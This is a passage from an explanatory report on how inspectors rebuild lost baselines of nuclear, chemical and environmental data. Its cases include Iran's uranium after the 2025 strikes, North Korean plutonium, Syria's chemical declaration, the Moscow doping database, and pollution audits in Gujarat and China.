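Recovery would start with a new declaration. Schiff proposes that Iran list the location, quantity and chemical form of its uranium at each enrichment level, along with all uranium movements and production since it restricted inspections in June 2025. A second list, for centrifuges, would cover surviving stocks, everything Iran has built or assembled since February 2021 and any undeclared enrichment plants. Inspectors would then need access to check both lists.

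The uranium list is easier to check, because inspectors can compare it with their own records. Rauf notes that the agency has an accurate count of the tagged storage cylinders from shortly before the strikes, sorted by quantity and enrichment level. Operators keep highly enriched uranium in small cylinders, about a metre long and 12 centimetres across, because too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The 60% material would need at least 16 of them. If there were 16, each would hold about 28 kg, so inspectors would have few cylinders to find, and any two missing would amount to more than a significant quantity.

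If every cylinder were found intact, inspectors could match the tags, measure the contents and account for that material without knowing where it had been. They would still need to check that Iran had not enriched more uranium since.

Damage makes the task harder, because workers would have to clear unexploded bombs, dig into collapsed tunnels and deal with toxic uranium compounds before inspectors could weigh anything. Rauf suggests that the agency's specialists help Iran recover the material and sort it by composition and enrichment, so that both can rebuild the accounts for each area. Iran itself may not know how much uranium the bombs scattered. Suppose inspectors recover 400 kg of the 60% material and Iran says that the explosions destroyed the other 40.9 kg. That remainder contains up to 24.5 kg of uranium-235, just under one significant quantity. Inspectors might confirm from traces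 in the rubble that some uranium escaped, but be unable to establish how much.

Inspectors have no centrifuge records equivalent to the cylinder records. Schiff describes counting every rotor (the spinning tube), every bellows (a flexible section of the tube), and the machines that produce them. Inspectors would tag each item as they counted it, so an untagged rotor found later would be evidence of undeclared production or of an incomplete declaration. Tagging would give inspectors a new baseline, but it would not reveal what Iran made and moved before they arrived.

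Inspectors would need procurement records and interviews to extend their account back to 2021. Suppose Iran bought enough carbon fibre for 15,000 rotors and inspectors could find or account for 14,000. At most 1,000 would be missing, provided the records covered all the fibre Iran obtained. Engineers could say how many rotors failed and how much fibre was wasted, which might account for some of the 1,000. But the strikes probably destroyed some of the records, attackers have killed leading scientists, and Iran probably divided knowledge of the programme among small groups to prevent leaks. Schiff concludes that even a fully cooperative government might be unable to give a complete account.

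So access and a recount could largely close the uranium gap, while the same steps plus records and interviews would only narrow the centrifuge gap. A successful uranium recount would also make hidden centrifuges less dangerous. By Ruhe's figures, enriching uranium to 60% takes 95 to 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. If inspectors had all the enriched material under seal, a secret plant would have to start from natural uranium and do that work itself. This would slow a secret programme but not stop it, because inspectors have not been able to track Iran's output of natural uranium since 2021.

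Inspectors can also look for a secret plant instead of trying to count every machine. Schiff recommends that any new agreement name the sites open to inspection, including Pickaxe Mountain, so the parties need not argue later over whether the agency has grounds to visit them.

### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran argues that the attacks changed its obligations. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it told the IAEA that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that going ahead with them would conflict with its essential security. Its mission in Vienna added in a September statement, published in Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026), that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. Iran also accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Israel began bombing in June 2025, one day after the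 IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance.

The agency replied that the agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it "under any circumstances". It also cited Article 68, which requires a special report "without delay" when an unusual incident may have led to a loss of nuclear material. The bombing of a uranium store is clearly such an incident, so the agreement covers attacks more than Iran suggests. The agency acknowledged that the situation was unprecedented and offered to consider Iran's safety and security concerns. In November 2026, after the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Grossi wrote to Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

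Iran's security argument is strongest for the location of the uranium, since a leak could give an attacker a target, and much weaker for sites whose locations are already public. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect. In the months before its June 2026 report, it had access only to the Bushehr power station, whose three units count as three of the 13. Iran had reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April, yet inspectors worked there from 1 to 3 June, so the danger of attack did not make inspection impossible there. Russia had an interest in that access. According to Rauf, it insisted on the 2025 inspections of refuelling at Bushehr to meet the terms of its own nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran.

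### The reports and the referral of 2026

In its June report the agency wrote that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium stockpile. It said the same about centrifuges, and wrote that its loss of continuity of knowledge needed to be addressed "with the utmost urgency". On 10 June the board told Iran to declare its remaining stocks and let inspectors verify them, but did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council.

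In June the US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which a final deal would decide what to do with the enriched uranium, including diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. Donald Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's Persian version of the IAEA's November report.

On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The board referred Iran for failing to explain uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites, a failure the board had ruled a breach in June 2025. The breach does not concern the centrifuges or the bombed sites. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement made for the resolution, explains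 that the IAEA's statute obliges the board to report such a finding and that the board had repeatedly delayed doing so to give Iran time. NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* notes that the referral does not automatically bring sanctions or authorise force, either of which Russia or China can veto.

The agency's report of 13 November went further than the June one. The agency had warned Iran in January that without reports and access it would be unable to rule out diversion. In November it wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. This is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything, as Tabnak also points out. In June the agency had called its lack of access to the declared uranium "a matter of proliferation concern", and Hürriyet Daily News quotes the November wording as "serious proliferation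 concern". Earlier in November, Iran had written that inspections would not resume "until the root causes of the present situation are addressed", according to the Associated Press, as relayed in JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the board's meeting on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

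The dispute is now largely about who moves first. Iran wants the threat of attack removed before normal inspections resume. Ruhe, writing for JINSA, a US policy group that favours pressure on Iran, wants a complete new baseline before any negotiation, but concedes such a settlement is highly unlikely. Schiff would write the declarations and inspection rights into the deal and grant sanctions relief in stages, for example when inspectors reach the bombed sites. Grossi has asked Iran for "gradual measures" and suggested in October that the two sides revisit the Cairo agreement.

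A staged approach could begin with the 60% uranium, which is the most dangerous material and the easiest to recount. Recounting the centrifuges would take much longer. Schiff argues that even an imperfect declaration of them would be useful, because inspectors could compare later findings with it and concealment would become harder. Inspectors could not use it to reconstruct what happened in the years since 2021, and any machines Iran left off the new list would remain unaccounted for until someone found them.

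## Rebuilding a baseline from physical evidence

Making plutonium, enriched uranium or nerve agent leaves physical traces that inspectors can measure years later, though a workshop that makes centrifuges may leave few. A reactor alters the atoms in its own structure, chemical plants fill tanks with waste, and dust settles on benches and pipes. These traces are harder for an operator to change than a ledger. Inspectors have used them to test declarations in North Korea, South Africa and Syria, with very different results.

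### North Korea's 90 grams

In its initial report to the IAEA in May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, roughly 1% of a significant quantity. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the Yongbyon laboratory where the work was done and took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

Laboratories can work out when somebody separated a sample of plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the count starts again from zero. After t years, the ratio of the two is:

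americium-241 / plutonium-241 = e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 / 14.3 ≈ 0.048 per year

Plutonium separated in the spring of 1990 should have had a ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of about 12% when tested in the summer of 1992. The ratio would have been 5% for plutonium separated one year before the test and 16% for plutonium separated three years before. The samples from Yongbyon pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

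The mix of plutonium isotopes also contradicted the report. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Plutonium from a single batch of fuel should have the same share in the product and in the waste. North Korea's product and waste did not match, so there was probably more plutonium matching the waste, and more waste matching the plutonium. North Korea offered innocent explanations, but the agency did not find them convincing.

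The inspectors could not work out a quantity from any of this, because a speck of dust has the same isotope ratios whether it came from a batch of 90 grams or 9 kilograms. To estimate the total, they needed the bulk of the waste. Separation leaves behind nearly all the fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, and for similar fuel their amount is roughly proportional to the amount of plutonium. A programme that had separated 8 kilograms would have had to store about 90 times as much fission product as one that had separated 90 grams.

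So the agency asked in February 1993 for access to two sites near the laboratory. US satellite photographs suggested that they were waste stores and that North Korea had tried to disguise them. North Korea said they were military sites and refused.

The reactor's fuel rods were another source of evidence. North Korea said it had replaced only a few damaged rods during a long shutdown in 1989. If so, most of the rods still in the core dated from the reactor's start in 1986 and would have absorbed far more neutrons than rods loaded in 1989. Inspectors could have tested this by measuring rods from known positions. But in the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded all of the roughly 8,000 rods without letting the agency set any aside, and mixed them so that nobody could reconstruct each rod's position.

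The agency had shown that the declared figure of 90 grams was false, but it could not produce a better one. The true amount could have been anywhere from a little over 90 grams to around 10 kg. The largest estimates assumed that North Korea had replaced the whole core in 1989. US intelligence estimated that the country might have had enough plutonium for one or two weapons.

### South Africa opens its records

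South Africa had a much larger programme to explain. It had enriched uranium since the 1970s. In its initial report, in October 1991, it listed a stock of highly enriched uranium but did not disclose that much of it had come from weapons. President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

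When a state has a history of production, inspectors may check its initial report against old operating records from both closed and running plants (Podvig, Diakov and colleagues, *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks*, 2017). In South Africa, the most important records came from the pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, which had made the country's weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors used these records to calculate how much the plant could have produced and compared the result with the declared stock.

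The calculation depends on uranium-235, which makes up about 0.71% of natural uranium. All the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant leaves in the product or in the depleted uranium, known as tails, or stays in the equipment. Suppose a plant processed 200 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 1,420 kg of uranium-235, and left 199 tonnes of tails at 0.40% uranium-235. The tails would contain about 796 kg, so about 624 kg should be in the product. If the tails might really be at 0.38% or 0.42%, the answer could be wrong by 40 kg either way, more than one and a half significant quantities.

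South Africa's accounts of its depleted uranium were weak in this respect. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the declared quantities were consistent with what the plant could have made. It had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete, but had warned that completeness is inherently hard to verify in a country with a long nuclear history.

Cooperation gave inspectors other ways to look for missing uranium, though it didn't make the measurements of the tails more accurate. They could visit places that South Africa had not declared and question people who had worked on the weapons. They examined two disused test shafts in the Kalahari desert and watched workers fill them in. Officials had destroyed the weapon designs, but records of the uranium put into the weapons and later removed had survived. To escape detection, a false declaration would have had to agree with all of this evidence,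 including whatever inspectors found at places they chose.

A government could still be selective about what it opened, and the search might have missed a small hidden stock. Podvig and colleagues accept that a judgement about completeness must rest on a state's record of openness as well as on technical data. They point out that Canada, Germany and Japan also had large civilian programmes when they joined the treaty, and that confidence in their first declarations grew over years of inspection. The IAEA did not reach its broader conclusion that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010.

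### Lifetime output from reactor graphite

North Korea's reactor uses graphite to slow its neutrons, as do many reactors that other countries built to make plutonium. The graphite stays in place while operators load and remove fuel around it, so it absorbs neutrons over the reactor's whole life. Specialists in nuclear archaeology use the graphite to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made.

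A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons. The same neutrons strike impurities in the graphite, such as boron. Natural boron has about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11, a ratio of 0.25. Boron-10 captures neutrons very readily and boron-11 hardly at all, so the ratio falls as exposure grows:

R = R₀ e^(−σΦ)

Here R₀ is the natural ratio and R the ratio in the sample. Φ is the exposure, the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, and σ measures how readily boron-10 captures them. For slow neutrons σ is about 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ square centimetres. If a sample has a ratio of 0.05, the exposure is ln(0.25 / 0.05) / σ, or about 4 × 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre. Analysts don't need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained, because they measure both isotopes in the same sample.

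Boron works only for fairly short exposures. At ten times the exposure in the example, the ratio would fall by a factor of about ten million, leaving no boron-10 to measure. For reactors that ran for decades, analysts use elements that change more slowly, such as titanium.

Analysts then use a computer model of the reactor to calculate how much plutonium the fuel beside each sample would have produced at the measured neutron exposure. Exposure is usually higher in the middle of the core than at the edges, so they take samples from many positions, fit a map of the whole core to the results and add up the plutonium across it. Finally, they subtract the plutonium the operator lost when separating it from the fuel.

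In Podvig and colleagues, Anatoly Diakov gives a standard error of less than 2% for a reactor's lifetime production. Once he allows for uncertain separation losses, the error rises to between 3% and 7%. The volume also lists estimated stocks of 128 tonnes of non-civilian plutonium for Russia and about 30 kg for North Korea. Applied to those stocks, the errors are:

| Relative error | Russia (128 tonnes) | North Korea (30 kg) |
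|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,560 kg, or 320 significant quantities | 0.6 kg, or less than 0.1 |
| 3% | 3,840 kg, or 480 significant quantities | 0.9 kg, or about 0.1 |
| 7% | 8,960 kg, or 1,120 significant quantities | 2.1 kg, or about 0.3 |

The actual errors would be somewhat larger, because they apply to everything a country has ever produced, including the plutonium that both countries have used in nuclear tests. Even so, the method could settle the question for a small producer, though for a large one the uncertainty could still amount to enough plutonium for hundreds of bombs.

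Combining estimates from several reactors might reduce the error. If ten reactors had each made a tenth of the 128 tonnes, and their 2% errors were independent, the error on the total would be about 810 kg. But analysts would probably use similar models and nuclear data for all ten, and any mistake in those would skew every estimate in the same direction.

Graphite measurements also could not resolve some of the gaps that governments have found in their own records. The United States reported a measured plutonium inventory of 95.4 tonnes, 2.4 tonnes less than its records implied. Podvig and colleagues note that it is not clear whether the missing material ever existed. A graphite survey could not settle this, because a 3% error on 95.4 tonnes is 2.9 tonnes, which is larger than the gap.

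The method also depends partly on information from the audited party. Once analysts have the graphite, they can measure exposure without the operator's help, but they need the core design, the type of fuel and some operating history to estimate how much plutonium was produced. If the operator misstates the fuel or conceals that it replaced some of the graphite, the estimate will be wrong. No equivalent method has been validated for production reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite.

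### What enrichment plants leave behind

Uranium enrichment leaves its own physical record in the tails. Natural uranium contains about 0.0055% uranium-234, which is lighter than uranium-235 and so moves into the product even more readily. The ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 in the tails depends on how highly the plant enriched its product.

That information can change the meaning of a pile of waste. Suppose inspectors find 1,000 tonnes of tails at 0.30% uranium-235, left over from natural uranium. Balancing the uranium-235 gives

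product = 1,000 × (0.71 − 0.30) / (E − 0.71) tonnes

where E is the product's enrichment in per cent. If the plant made 4% reactor fuel, it produced about 125 tonnes. If it made 90% weapons-grade uranium, it produced about 4.6 tonnes, enough for more than 160 significant quantities. Without the isotope ratio, inspectors would have only the operator's word for which it was.

In practice the ratio is hard to interpret. The uranium-234 content of natural uranium can vary by more than 10% from one sample to another, which may obscure the difference inspectors are looking for. Uranium recovered from used reactor fuel, which some plants also enriched, has a different composition. Inspectors would have to know what uranium a plant enriched and sample every type of tails it produced over its life. Podvig and colleagues cite a US National Academy of Sciences conclusion that experts still need to develop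 an accurate method.

This gap is serious because the quantities are large. Russia has produced about 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and the United States about 800. A 1% error would be 12 tonnes for Russia and 8 for the United States, enough for 400 to 600 weapons.

### Syria's incomplete chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under the threat of US air strikes. The month before, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin had killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria gave the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the convention, a declaration of its chemicals, weapons and production sites, and the OPCW began checking it.

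Syria's declared chemicals left the country in 2014 for destruction abroad, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But by 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. One amendment, in 2014, added a facility for making ricin, a poison from castor beans.

Samples were one reason to doubt Syria's account. Around the start of 2015, samples from a military research site that Syria had not declared contained traces linked to the nerve agents sarin and VX. In September 2020, inspectors sampled large storage containers at another site and found an undiluted chemical warfare agent. As in North Korea, the results showed that the account was incomplete, but inspectors could not infer from them how much agent Syria had made or where the rest was.

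The OPCW has recorded 26 issues with Syria's declaration since 2014. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the OPCW's monthly report for May, states that Syria had resolved only seven of them. The other 19 involved "large quantities" of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had not verified.

In December 2024, rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, whose government had written the declaration, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now had information that more than 100 others might have been involved. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 of these, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. They concluded that Syria might have to declare at least four of the sites they had visited.

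Sampling can take months and still leave questions unresolved, as one find shows. In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. In January 2026 they returned for four more samples, which revealed a second agent. The OPCW gave Syria the results of those tests in May.

The largest discovery came from a search that began early that month. At undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central areas, inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. According to Arab 48 (May 2026), Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs similar to those used in a 2017 attack at Ltamenah and 25 munitions like those fired at Ghouta. The mission also reported ingredients for sarin.

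Chemical sampling alone would probably never have revealed many of these weapons. *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (News, 2026) reports that in September a US envoy described the munitions awaiting destruction as empty bombs and rockets. If nobody had ever filled them, there would have been no agent on them to detect. Inspectors needed access to the old government's storage sites, which the new government provided.

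Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a UN News story, reports that France told the Security Council the discovery was only beginning to reveal the hidden programme. This fits the evidence better than the story's own description of the discovery as closing a long-standing gap in Syria's accounting, which is too strong given how few of the suspected sites inspectors had reached.

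In June Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, the empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs. In November, almost two years after Assad fell, the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, reported that her staff had also identified suspected weapons equipment earlier that month, according to Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a dispatch from Syria's state news agency.

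The OPCW's executive council restored Syria's voting and other rights in July 2026, but this does not mean that Syria's declaration was complete. Member states had suspended the rights in 2021 until Syria completed three measures, including resolving every outstanding issue. Syria had completed none of them as of May 2026, but in November 2025 the members had allowed the council to restore the rights in view of "any progress made".

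Russia, an ally of the former government, disputes much of this. *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (The National, 2026) reports that Russia's UN ambassador said in September that the OPCW was looking for hidden weapons in order to accuse Assad's government of using them, and that any such claim needed clear, verifiable evidence. The new authorities have an interest in blaming their predecessors, and their own teams took part in the searches. This matters for deciding who made or used a particular bomb, but less for checking the declaration, because the Syrian state must declare its chemical weapons whichever government is in power, and inspectors have seen the munitions for themselves.

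Syria is willing to cooperate but still does not fully know what it inherited. The OPCW had received about 50,000 pages of documents by the time of its March 2026 report, and its staff had to register and analyse each page. By November Syria said it had handed over more than 100,000, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (November 2026). Some physical evidence has also disappeared. In January inspectors visiting the Aleppo area learned that 75 undeclared cylinders were missing from a site that Syria had reported to them, and the army opened an investigation. Inspectors had to leave the country in March because of threats to their safety, and Syria's UN envoy says Israeli attacks have at times stopped the work.

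### Demolition, mixed waste and too few samples

The methods used on graphite and tails work only if those materials still exist. Many states have converted or demolished old production plants, and some have dismantled reactors. Paper records may be gone too. When Britain reconstructed its account of highly enriched uranium in 2006, it found that companies had destroyed many of the early files because the law required them to keep such records for only 30 years. An inspector who has neither the plant nor its files may still find waste or contaminated soil, but these seldom give a reliable total.

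Mixing waste can destroy information even when no waste is lost. Suppose North Korea had poured waste from separations in 1989 and 1991 into one tank, in amounts that left equal quantities of plutonium-241 when inspectors took a sample in the summer of 1992. The older waste would have an americium ratio of 16% and the newer 5%. The mixture would show about 10%, the same as waste from a single separation in mid-1990, so inspectors might accept a false account. Dust on a laboratory bench can be more informative than a full tank, because particles from different batches may remain separate and analysts can test them one by one.

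States do not always agree on when nuclear material in waste no longer counts. The IAEA requires it to be "practically irrecoverable" before safeguards end, while the United States can remove material from its accounts if it is protected against theft. Soviet underground tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan left significant amounts of plutonium. The United States, Russia and Kazakhstan thought somebody might dig it up, and in 2012 they finished a joint project to secure it. According to Podvig and colleagues, nobody has declared the plutonium to the IAEA, and it is apparently not in any country's inventory.

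Proving a declaration false takes fewer samples than completing it. Suppose 10 out of 100 suspected sites contain undeclared weapons and inspectors visit 20 at random. By the sampling formula used for drums, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten, but on average they will find only two. Inspectors improve these odds by using documents and interviews to choose the most promising sites, as the OPCW has done in Syria. A clean sample from a site is weak evidence if the inspectors tested the wrong room or the agent had already broken down.

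A reactor's graphite may indicate how much plutonium the reactor made, but even a perfect estimate of past production would not show how much the state later removed from its inventory. Most of the plutonium that the United States has removed went into waste, and nuclear tests consumed much of the rest. Podvig and colleagues warn that removals usually leave no physical evidence that anyone can check independently. If a state claims that it used 500 kg in tests, inspectors need records of those tests, preferably from someone other than the state.

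## Finding records and measurements the audited party does not control

Someone other than the audited party may hold a copy of a missing record or be able to repeat a measurement. For example, inspectors in Iraq used foreign suppliers' records, and satellites photograph Iran's bombed sites without Iran's permission. But outside sources are not automatically independent. A person who leaks a database may have a grudge, and an outside auditor may want the client's business next year.

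### Two copies of the Moscow database

Moscow's anti-doping laboratory kept its test results in a database called LIMS (laboratory information management system). In November 2015 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the anti-doping rules for international sport, declared Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, non-compliant because the Russian state had organised the manipulation of doping tests. WADA wanted the database because it could show which positive tests the laboratory had concealed. According to The Sports Integrity Initiative (2019), a news site, Russian authorities cited their own criminal investigation as the reason for not providing a copy.

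WADA obtained a copy of the Moscow laboratory's testing database from a whistleblower in October 2017. The Sports Integrity Initiative reports that the copy was a backup dated 3 September 2015 and that it probably came from Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director, and a colleague. According to WADA (2017), it contained all testing data from January 2012 to August 2015. It did not include the raw instrument readings behind the results.

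In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA on the condition that Russia hand over the laboratory's data by the end of the year. Russia missed the deadline, and a WADA team copied the data in Moscow in January 2019. The investigators now had two versions of the same database, along with the raw files that should support the second. Reuters' *WADA to Begin Assessing Russian Doping Data* (2019) describes how they loaded more than 1.5 million files and rebuilt the laboratory's systems virtually to pair the different kinds of data.

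A very high percentage of the data matched the whistleblower's copy. This was good evidence that the copy was real, since a forger would have struggled to invent years of results that agreed with files still in Moscow. But WADA found thousands of changes. Hundreds of suspected positive tests in the 2015 copy were missing from the 2019 version, and someone had deleted or altered the raw files behind them. The investigators also concluded that someone had planted messages in the 2019 version to suggest that Rodchenkov had falsified results to extort money from athletes.

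The comparison alone could not establish which copy was false, because if a positive test appears in only one, someone may have removed it from the other or added it to this one. The investigators settled this by examining the computers and disks. A report by WADA's compliance committee, quoted by the Russian news agency TASS, describes significant deletions and alterations in December 2018 and January 2019. Whoever made them had back-dated computer systems and files to make the data appear unchanged since 2015. All the activity on one disk had a creation date of 6 July 2016, and all the activity on another had a creation date of 5 July 2016. Russia said the laboratory's server had used the disks constantly, but a disk in constant use should have many different dates.

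The Russian Investigative Committee, the state body that ran the criminal investigation, maintains that the data are authentic and says that the laboratory's former managers logged in to the database from the United States and Germany in 2015 and 2016. Those logins are a fair reason to ask who changed entries in those years, but they can't account for changes in December 2018 and January 2019, when the laboratory was under Russian control. Even RUSADA's head, Yury Ganus, thought the inconsistencies were too significant to be accidental. According to Sport Resolutions' *Russian Anti-Doping boss says data from a Moscow laboratory has been manipulated*, he said that most of the changes were to entries and dates, and that little was erased outright.

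In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled unanimously that RUSADA was non-compliant because it had failed to procure the authentic data. The court imposed sanctions for two years rather than the four WADA had requested, but said the lighter penalty did not validate the conduct of RUSADA or the Russian authorities (CAS, 2020). RUSADA rejected the findings on manipulation but did not appeal.

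WADA's case was that RUSADA had not met the condition for its reinstatement (WADA, 2021). It never accused RUSADA itself of altering anything. WADA therefore had to prove that the data were not authentic, but not who had changed them. A verification body gets the same advantage if it makes delivery of a genuine record a condition in advance.

The cases against athletes were harder to save. The leaked copy could show that a result had once existed, but WADA often needed the missing raw readings to prosecute. The investigators had identified 298 athletes with the most suspicious samples, and Inside the Games, a sports news site, reports that the tampering could hamper up to 145 cases. The court ordered RUSADA to do everything possible to find the complete data, and RUSADA replied that it had no jurisdiction over the data.

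The copy was independent of the 2019 handover because it had left the laboratory years earlier. But Rodchenkov, who ran the laboratory until late 2015, could have altered entries before anyone made the backup. Investigators can check an individual athlete's entry by retesting the stored urine sample, if it survives and nobody has tampered with it. A leak also covers only what somebody copied, and WADA's had nothing on tests after August 2015. Most audited parties have no former director who can supply a backup.

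### Auditors whom the polluters hired and paid

When nobody has copied the record, an outsider may be able to repeat the measurement. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that the outsider's pay matters.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, so an honest auditor risks losing clients to a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

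The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
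- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. These "back-checks" were unannounced and covered the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

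A 20% back-check rate is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If the colleges choose each visit to back-check independently, an auditor who falsifies ten visits has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of having none of them checked.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without telling the auditors there that this might happen, which allows a comparison of the two systems. "Dust" here means suspended particles in the smoke from a plant's boiler.

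| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, while 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which could suggest false reporting, but honest plants could produce the same pattern by cleaning up only as much as the law required. The back-checks ruled out that explanation, because the true readings were widely spread.

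Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system, so the difference did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered. They also argue that each reform depends on the others. For example, an auditor with a higher fee but no back-checks could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately.

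About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator seldom imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore risked little by reporting honestly. The size of the average fall is also uncertain, because it partly reflects a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although the researchers give good reasons to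 think the high readings were genuine.

The colleges were independent because they never audited plants of this type and the plants did not pay them. Their readings could still mislead, because plants knew when auditors were coming and could have run their filters just for that day. Part of the gap between the auditors' and the colleges' readings under the old system may therefore be the plants' doing. This can't explain why the new system narrowed the gap, since its auditors also arranged their visits in advance. Over more than two years, the colleges might start to collude with the auditors, a risk that Duflo and colleagues acknowledge.

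Back-checkers also sampled only where the auditor had sampled, so they tested whether the reports were correct but would have missed an undeclared pipe. Nobody can measure last year's pollution now unless it left a lasting physical trace.

### Taking local officials out of the reporting chain

An automatic monitor can send measurements directly to the verification body before the audited party can edit them. China introduced such a system for air quality in its cities from 2012 to 2014.

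Until then, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. Local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, including air pollution targets, so they had a reason to leave out the worst hours or report lower numbers. Under the new system, each station sent its data to the central government in real time. The instruments and method for measuring PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, stayed the same.

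*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Automation would not change the air itself, so a sudden jump in readings would suggest that officials had been under-reporting. Reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, equal to 35% of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and neither did the monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities.

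The new system required readings from at least 20 hours a day instead of 12, but the researchers found that this alone would not have produced the jump. Cities could also switch before their deadline and might have chosen a clean season to hide the jump. Among cities that switched exactly on the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms.

Officials seem to have altered mainly the figures that mattered to them. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide counted for much less. Nitrogen dioxide showed a 6% jump, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear jump. The problem also varied greatly between cities. Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically significant increase, and poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger ones.

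Greenstone and colleagues also used the new data to estimate what the old readings should have been. They trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on data from after automation to predict PM10 from satellite haze measurements and the weather. When they applied it to the earlier period, the average was 29% above what officials had reported. This is a rare case of researchers rebuilding a past baseline from an outside record, though they had to assume that the relationship between haze, weather and PM10 had not changed.

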